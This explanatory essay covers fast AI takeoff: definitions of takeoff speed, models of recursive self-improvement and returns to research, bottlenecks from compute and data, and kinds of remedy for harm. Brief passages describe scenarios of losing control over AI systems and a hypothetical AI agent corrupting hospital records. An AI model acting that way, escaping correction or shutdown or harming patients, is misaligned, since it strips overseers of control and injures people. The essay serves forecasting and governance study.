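# Fast takeoff in AI: how likely it is, and whether harm could be remedied afterwards

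## What is a fast takeoff, and what would count as a remedy?

In a fast takeoff, AI makes at least three years of progress, measured at the pace of the early 2020s, in one year or less. The usual explanation of how this could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better, with or without people involved. Researchers disagree about whether this process would speed up or slow to a stop, and about how it would affect the people living through it.

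### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

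Good gave no timescale, and an explosion in his sense could take decades. He also treated the explosion as certain, but even if a machine can design a better machine, each further improvement may be harder than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Good's machine excels at everything, but the loop only requires skill at AI research. The important threshold is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every step of developing their successors without people. A system could reach it and still be poor at other tasks, such as plumbing.

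The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Before crossover, the feedback from one improvement to the next can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google saves 0.05% of its staff time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

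### How fast is "fast"?

In December 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a leap in AI capability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", after which one system could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades to develop. He reasoned that an AI could work on its own design. It would treat finding a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories like any other problem, but because it uses such an algorithm itself, it could adopt the improved version and start on the next problem with a better mind. He compared this to a bond whose owner reinvests the interest instead of spending it.

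Whether a takeoff took only hours mattered less to Yudkowsky than the phrase suggests. Ten days later he wrote that his argument would still hold if a takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. So the time people have to act depends on when they find out as well as on how fast the takeoff is.

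Hanson's main objection concerned concentration more than speed. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people and might greatly raise economic growth. But he found it implausibly extreme that a single project, with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would go within weeks from losing to one person with ordinary tools to taking over the world. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that looks back on these scenarios, describes the typical one as a small team with very little compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems). By contrast, *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

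Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between the first human-level machine and a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He chose these categories because they differ in what people could do in response. A slow takeoff gives societies time to adapt and respond. In a fast one, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", as quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the chapter. The outcome would then depend on preparations already in place.

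Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, partly because a human-level machine could make easy gains by reading the whole internet or running on more hardware. A good objection, raised in discussion on the *Superintelligence 6* page, is that developers would probably have used up such gains before reaching human level. The objection has held up for reading the internet, at least, since developers trained language models on much of the public web long before those models could do research.

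Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, measured roughly the same period as Bostrom but called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades. A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast on theirs, and the two-year takeoff that would have satisfied Yudkowsky is slow on theirs.

All these definitions depend on an agreed moment when AI reaches human level, but real systems have been far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Takeoff speed is now usually measured by how many years of earlier progress fit into a year or a few months. One common yardstick for progress is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimated that it grows about tenfold a year. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from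 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that effective training compute doubles about every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year. At these rates, three years of progress multiplies effective compute by about 1,000 to 4,000, which by Forethought's conversion is roughly the jump from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023).

The threshold for a fast takeoff is therefore one such jump in a year, which is much less extreme than Yudkowsky's scenario and need not end in superintelligence. The conversion also assumes that capability will keep responding to effective compute as it has in the past. Genewein and colleagues treated this as an open question, and allowed for anything from explosive change over months to slow shifts over decades. They noted that self-reinforcing growth usually meets friction and flattens into an S-shaped curve, and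 that nobody knows where that would happen here.

### The three feedback loops

Forethought distinguished three ways AI systems could contribute to their own improvement. In the software loop, they improve training algorithms, data and the methods that developers apply after training. In the chip-design loop, they do the kind of research done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots do everything from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, so that the number of chips grows.

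A loop's generation time is how long one trip around it takes. For software, the main delay is training a new leading model, which Forethought put at about three months. Refining a finished model takes much less time. Getting a new chip design into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Software is also easier to automate, because all the work happens on computers and AI companies can generate the training data from their own workflows. Much of the knowledge in chip-making passes from master to apprentice inside other firms. Forethought therefore expected the software loop to start first and run fastest. If that loop made progress accelerate without more or better chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

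Training rounds of three months would still slow a takeoff. Four rounds fit into a year, so each would have to yield nine months' worth of ordinary progress for the takeoff to be fast, unless the rounds grew shorter or refinements after training supplied much of the progress. A takeoff within hours is hard to reconcile with systems that take months to train.

The software loop is the quickest but also the most likely to stall. Forethought put the chance that it would accelerate without the others at about 50%, compared with about 90% for all three together, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. In one of its scenarios, a software explosion quickly produces about a thousandfold gain and then slows, and chips drive progress later, starting at a slower pace. The thousandfold gain would barely qualify as a fast takeoff if it happened within a year. In another scenario, neither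 software nor chip design is enough, so progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only once factories contribute too.

Forethought expected a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. An explosion that needed new chips would also involve the countries that make them, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A software explosion, the fastest route, would probably have the fewest outside witnesses, because a better training method inside a company's data centre is easier to hide than a chip factory.

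### Speed, date and harm

A takeoff's start date is separate from its speed. A takeoff could begin next year and last two decades, or begin in 2060 and last four months. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI predictions, lists that forecast as incorrect. The error in his date doesn't refute his argument about the self-improvement loop.

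A fast takeoff could also be either continuous or discontinuous. In its textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls a takeoff continuous when gains follow existing trends and discontinuous when capabilities jump away from them. A continuous takeoff would give more warning to anyone tracking the trend, and CeSIA thinks regulators could more easily act in time.

A fast takeoff is not harmful by definition. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky expected the default outcome to be bad, but he also described a desired one, in which the AI keeps good values through every change it makes to itself. A slow takeoff could also go badly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well on the whole,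 but is not unambiguously safer. *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is more pessimistic, arguing that powerful AI systems would find it hard not to take people's belongings if people moved, by comparison, as slowly as plants. That difference in speed could arise even if the takeoff lasted decades.

These writers worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A takeoff could also bring more familiar harms, such as people using AI to launch a cyberattack on a power grid.

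### The four kinds of remedy

A remedy is anything people do once a harm has begun to stop it, reverse it, compensate for it or hold someone responsible. Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's computers and starts corrupting patient records. Engineers stop the harm by cutting off the agent's access and reverse it by restoring the records from a backup. Some patients will have received the wrong treatment in the meantime, and compensation pays them for injuries that nobody can undo. Holding someone responsible might mean a fine, a prison sentence or a public finding of fault against the developer or the hospital, though the patients may get nothing from it.

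Each of these can fail while the others still work. Stopping requires a system that people can still shut down, so it is the first to fail when they lose control. Reversal requires an intact earlier state to return to. A backup provides one for data, but deaths cannot be reversed. Compensation requires living claimants and somebody able to pay. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. A risk is uninsurable if the possible loss is too large for any insurer or company to cover, or would leave no working court to award damages. Responsibility requires a culprit within the reach of a functioning legal system.

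Engineers can often cut off a system without knowing who was at fault. The other remedies depend much more on damage assessment, which means establishing what happened, what caused it, who was harmed and how large the loss is. Investigators can also do this after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could easily have become a catastrophe, while there is still time to use the findings.

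### Rules before a harm and rules after it

Some rules apply before anything has gone wrong, such as driving tests, licences for nuclear plants, and safety evaluations that a developer must pass before releasing a model. Others apply once somebody has been harmed, as when a victim sues or a prosecutor brings charges. A court that acts afterwards knows what happened, and it leaves alone the projects that hurt nobody. The prospect of a lawsuit can also prevent harm, because a developer who expects to pay for an accident has reason to avoid one. But this incentive stops growing once the damages exceed the developer's assets, since a firm worth ten billion dollars has no more to lose from a judgment of ten trillion than from one of ten billion.

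Rules that apply before a harm occurs can work even if the developer couldn't pay damages or no victim would survive to sue. However, they require a regulator who knows what to look for, and they burden careful developers as well as reckless ones. Mandatory insurance falls between rules that apply before a harm and rules that apply after it, since developers pay premiums before an accident and the insurance compensates victims afterwards. Even rules that apply after a harm usually have to exist before it. Many legal systems, for example, bar prosecutors from punishing conduct that was lawful at the time.

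Speed matters to remedies because courts, legislatures and investigators take months or years to do their work. When AI progresses at an ordinary pace, the findings of a year-long inquiry can still apply to much of what people are using. If three years of progress happened during that year, the developer might have replaced the faulty system several times, and a new law that took another year to pass would regulate systems nobody used any more. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, including agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts. Some remedies still work after a long delay. A court can order payment years late if the court, the records and a solvent payer still exist, but engineers can prevent harm from a running system only by stopping it before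 the damage is done.

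## Under what conditions does self-improvement speed up instead of fizzling out?

The software loop speeds up if each improvement raises the productivity of automated researchers faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses invented numbers to show how self-improvement can speed up or fizzle out. In the example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen. Although the workforce doubles each time, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If the number of papers instead rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings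 take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Taken literally, that series fits infinitely many doublings into eight months. The dividing line is a paper count that exactly doubles each time, which gives steady exponential growth.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers in it

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, wrote it in this form:

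dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of A as δ × L^λ ÷ A^β, so the same team improves the software more slowly as it gets better.

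With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate therefore falls for ever. Jones suggested that the economy had escaped this because technology allowed the population, and with it the supply of researchers, to keep growing. AI offers a much faster way to enlarge the workforce. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

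growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

In a software intelligence explosion C stays constant, so only the last exponent matters. Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When research labour grows steadily, software efficiency grows r times as fast. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1.

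Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent on A when the equation gives the speed of progress instead of the growth rate. That exponent is 1+λ−β. Both it and the returns to research equal 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar threshold with a different model, in which gains in AI capability feed back into research after a delay. The loop becomes self-amplifying when a small gain produces enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. This can happen at any level of intelligence, so a system only as good as its human colleagues could set off the acceleration if the returns were high enough, and might not do so even if it were far better than them if the returns were too low.

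### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because r also describes how human effort has improved software. The basic method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

The research group Epoch AI did a more careful version of this for computer vision. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure effort, Epoch counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson compared this with Epoch's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), reinforcement learning (1.6) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5). For algorithms in general, they estimated r at about 4, based on efficiency gains of 28% a year and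 growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, but they advised treating that figure with great caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Efficiency figures for training leave out what developers gain afterwards, by fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools, and new abilities that nobody can express as a saving in compute. They thought each omission might double r, and arrived at a range of about 1 to 4. They halved this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made all the past gains while their supply of computing power was growing. The halving alone would lower the computer-vision estimate from 1.4 to 0.7, so their case for r being above 1 depends on the upward adjustments, its least well measured part. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming the stock of chips stayed fixed and people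 didn't intervene.

Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, working with Epoch, estimated r at 1.9 for language models (range 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for computer vision (range 0.7 to 2.1). The language-model figure is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) took central values of 1.2 to 1.9 from that work. They calculated that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at the 2026 pace would take about five weeks. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the evidence as limited and the model as stylised.

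All these figures rely on counts of authors or employees, which are a crude measure of research effort. The number of people working on AI has grown partly because the field became fashionable and well paid. If the newcomers were less productive than the veterans, effort grew more slowly than the headcount, and the true r is higher than the estimate. If each researcher also had far more computing power every year, some of the progress came from that added computing power, which would make the true r lower.

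### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2, and the first doubling of software efficiency, A, takes four months. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A to the power 0.1, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 30 months, compared with 40 at a constant pace. If λ is instead 0.5 and β is 0.6, r falls to 0.83, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 56 months.

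The accelerating case is therefore less than twice as fast as the fizzling one. Neither is a fast takeoff, which would require at least this thousandfold gain within twelve months.

This calculation leaves out the jump in research labour that may come when AI systems become able to do the whole job. A company can run far more copies of a model than it has human researchers. If labour rises a hundredfold at that point, research runs about 16 times as fast from the first day (100^0.6 ≈ 16), and the ten doublings take about two months.

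| Case | λ | β | r | Ten doublings without a jump | Ten doublings after a hundredfold jump in labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 30 months | 1.9 months |
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 40 months | 2.5 months |
| Slowing down | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 56 months | 5.6 months |
| Slowing down, with heavy duplication | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 81 months | 20 months |

The initial jump in labour matters much more than whether progress then accelerates or slows. In the first case, software efficiency would have to double forty times, a trillionfold improvement, for compounding alone to make research sixteen times as fast. With a hundredfold jump, even the third case, where r is below 1 and progress slows from the start, produces a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) in under six months. A jump of about fivefold in the first case, or about twentyfold in the third, would produce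 the same gain within a year. A fast takeoff is therefore possible without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

In the fourth case, automated researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, so a hundred times as many of them speed up research only fourfold, and the ten doublings take 20 months. This could happen, because copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas. Historical estimates of r don't help much in judging how likely it is, because from steady growth in researchers and software we can infer only the ratio of λ to β, not either exponent separately. With the same r of 1.2, a hundredfold rise in labour speeds up research a hundredfold if λ is 1, but only fourfold if λ is 0.3.

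Chan and colleagues calculated a tenfold acceleration in a year and a half, but that result also depends on more than r. In the first case of the table, which has no jump, r is also 1.2, yet the pace takes about four and a half years to rise tenfold. Only a faster start or a wider gap between the exponents shortens this to a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at about the running costs of 2026, the compute of a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands. Eth and Davidson pointed out that the first systems able to do everything may be very expensive to run. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. They still expected the cost to fall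 soon afterwards, and guessed that the time software efficiency takes to double would drop from about six months to one or two months, a speed-up of three to six times.

The jump is also unlikely to happen in one day. AI systems that do most of the work free people to concentrate on the rest, so the pace would pick up well before the last task was automated, and the same speed-up would be spread over a longer period.

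### Loops take time

When r is above 1, Jones's equation with AI labour produces a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord wasn't sure that anybody in the field expects this to actually happen. Researchers who use such a model usually claim only that it fits part of the trajectory before a limit takes over, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later fills its island.

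His correction addresses a more basic problem than the limits. In the equation, AI systems benefit from each discovery the instant they make it, but in practice somebody has to test the discovery, and often train a new model, before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore modelled self-improvement as a series of steps, each taking one generation time. If the generation time is fixed, or shrinks but never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, and each step adds a finite amount. Efficiency can then grow extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite, whatever the returns are.

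To reach a singularity, the self-improvement loop must repeat infinitely many times in a finite period, so the time per step must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. Steps of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total grows without limit, whereas steps of a year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to only two years. Once this condition holds, the gain per step hardly matters. It can even get smaller each time, as long as the total gain grows without limit.

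Ord's illustration comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI theory, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computer speed would be infinite.

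Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but every later one takes three months. At the four-year mark, where Solomonoff's series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After that, they get sixteen times faster every year. This growth is rapid, but its rate is constant and it never reaches a singularity. If the minimum doubling time were one month, speed would eventually rise about four-thousandfold a year. So the minimum doubling time, more than the returns, determines how fast growth eventually becomes.

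Eth and Davidson had considered the same problem for training runs, which take months. They suggested that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, any number would fit into eight. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. The arithmetic is correct, but efficiency gains used to shorten runs are not available for better models, and the runs would have to keep getting shorter indefinitely. Ord thought it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites its scaffold, the program that feeds it instructions and connects it to its tools. But a loop that leaves the model unchanged would probably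 soon run out of improvements.

Ord expected an explosion to pass through four phases. At first, people do the research and efficiency grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its floor, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper than at the start, assuming that each step still improves the system by about the same percentage. Finally, efficiency approaches a ceiling and growth slows. The ceiling could lie far below the best possible mind, for instance if the training data lacked information the system needed, or if silicon chips or neural networks turned out to be limited.

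If the percentage gain rises with each step, growth can remain faster than exponential even if every generation takes the same amount of time. In the continuous equation, faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity occurs only in a narrow band of cases, but in Ord's stepwise model it is the normal result whenever returns are high enough.

Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not conclude that it is safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

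### The choice of measure

The equations treat A as a single number, but nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence, and Ord showed that the choice of measure can alter the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. People who disagree about whether AI progress is exponential may therefore just be using different measures.

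Singularities depend less on the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, so switching between the two cannot make a singularity appear or vanish. But some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. As the system's reliability approaches 100%, this time goes to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%.

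The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, doesn't capture every way a system can improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality, and another system might do the same tasks with much less compute.

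Growth in efficiency alone may also fall short. Computing power that kept doubling forever would solve many problems, but it might not solve those whose answers can't be checked automatically. Ord pointed out that a model in which only efficiency (A) grows describes an explosion of labour, with ever more copies of the same researcher at work. He regarded this model as a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to become more intelligent.

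He also concludes that measurements over any finite period cannot prove that an explosion is under way, or rule one out, unless the researcher assumes a particular equation. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on returns at every later level of ability, and high returns later can make up for low returns now. Suppose that a system's measured ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the usual equation this looks like the approach to a singularity, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the system never reaches one.

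Ord still counts r above 1 as evidence for an explosion and r below 1 as evidence against it, but only limited evidence. Most of the estimates lie near the boundary, where tiny differences in returns lead to very different futures, and the measurements are rough. He suggested tracking how r changes over time and how far the generation time can fall, and proposed requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for training. Generation time is easier to observe than intelligence, and a company presumably knows how long its training runs take.

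### More copies or better copies

Jones's equation also implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, found this implausible for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). If it were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI systems produce per unit of compute on the tasks they can do. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. The model holds the chips and the human workforce fixed.

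A software intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes enormously productive at some tasks, but people still have to do the rest, and those slower tasks limit overall progress. Suppose a company can write and run a million experiments a day, but only its human staff can decide which results to trust. Making the AI even faster would change little. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the AI workforce doesn't grow, so the same fixed stock of compute is spread more thinly across them.

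Each kind of progress has its own r, and whether progress accelerates depends on the lower one. Tadepalli estimated r for efficiency at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research staff at leading AI companies.

Capability was harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. He started from METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and used the tasks in METR's test to estimate how work is divided between short and long jobs. On those figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. He attributed a little under half of the time horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. He also had to assume how much the unautomated tasks would hold back the automated ones, since no direct estimate exists. The result was 3.45, with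 a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges of his inputs. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of them, capability returns in 85%, and both in only 49%. That 49% is the share of combinations that cross the threshold when the ranges span the published evidence, which is weak. Tadepalli cautions that it is not the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so the speed at which AI gets cheaper to run is the more likely obstacle.

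That speed is also the least certain input. Tadepalli combined four estimates, which range from about 1.1 times to 3.2 times as efficient each year (continuous growth rates of 0.09 to 1.17). None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. Companies would therefore do more to settle the question by publishing how quickly their models are getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance than another refinement of the theory would.

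The capability estimate is less reliable than its comfortable margin suggests. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which research projects often lack. If AI systems improve faster at well-defined tasks than at the rest of research, the time horizon overstates how much research work they can take over, and capability could be the obstacle after all.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out several things that could change the answer in either direction. It includes only the compute that developers use to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments cannot slow progress in the model. It treats AI systems that choose research directions better than the best people as merely more efficient, although that ability could be their most powerful advantage. People always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so the model cannot describe what happens after full automation.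 Like Jones's equation, it runs in continuous time, so generation time has no effect. Ord's warning about the boundary also applies to the estimate of 1.07, because lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would turn the central case from an explosion into a fizzle.

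## Would limits on computing power, data or human judgement stop it?

A company that had automated its research could run a great many AI researchers. They would still need chips to test their ideas, data to train new models, and enough judgement to choose the ideas worth testing. A shortage of any one of these could hold up the research.

The shortage would have to be fairly severe to prevent a fast takeoff, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates that software efficiency triples each year and that the compute used to train models grows four- to fivefold. If compute kept growing at that rate, software progress would have to run about six times as fast as usual to fit three years of AI progress into one. A limit therefore prevents a fast takeoff only if it keeps software progress below about six times its usual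 pace.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a thousand researchers share one machine that runs one experiment a day. Another thousand might add nothing, because the machine would still run one experiment a day, or they might add a lot by planning each experiment more carefully, replacing one large test with several small ones, or getting more out of old results.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. A standard formula for research effort, F, is:

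F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If γ is one half and labour rises a thousandfold while K stays fixed, research effort rises about 266-fold when σ is 2, 32-fold when σ is 1 and twofold when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.5, even infinite labour could not more than double research effort.

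Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation in place of labour alone. If σ is above 1, a software intelligence explosion has the usual condition, returns to research (r) above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 when compute and labour have equal weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people could then set one off without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

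They estimated σ from how companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. For each company and year they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

They then fitted two versions of the model. In the raw-compute version, researchers work with computing power of any kind, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. In the frontier-experiments version, researchers work with experiments about as large as the company's leading model, so the relevant quantity is research compute divided by the compute used to train that model. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing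 without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because computing gets cheaper relative to staff in one and more expensive in the other. Over the decade, pay made up a shrinking share of research costs. In the raw-compute version, this was because companies were buying cheaper computing power in place of people. In the frontier-experiments version, leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment at their scale rose faster than pay, so companies were paying ever more for something they couldn't do without.

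Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The raw-compute result stayed between 1.5 and 2.8 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but it fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated chip prices differently.

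The usual reply to the objection that computing power would limit a takeoff is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, about 700-fold by 2026. A company that once had enough chips for one such experiment can now run hundreds on them. But the same algorithms also improve the company's leading model. If it keeps training the largest model it can, a test at that scale uses as large a share of its chips as before. Experiments that need less computing power help only if small ones predict what will work in large models. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate in this way wouldn't change the outcome, so the AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

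There is some evidence that small tests miss much of the benefit of better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better pretraining algorithms cut compute needs 2.5-fold a year for models at the frontier, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas, then, help mainly at large scale. Developers limited to their existing chips might run out of ideas that work at the scale those chips allow.

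### Training time and training data

Each new model takes months to train, which limits how quickly AI systems can build their successors. A developer could shorten a training run by moving chips to it from experiments, which use most of the research compute, but it would then know less about what to train. This trade-off slows the feedback loop but does not stop it.

Data is a more serious problem, because nobody can just reallocate it. Tom Davidson of Forethought gave the optimistic view in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. AI systems can write mathematics and coding problems, keep those with verified answers, and train their successors on them. AI research should be one of the easier fields to practise this way, because programs can often test code and AI companies already employ the experts. Other fields would require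 an AI that learns from far fewer examples. Davidson thinks that is achievable because people do it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects that "the market economy will find a way".

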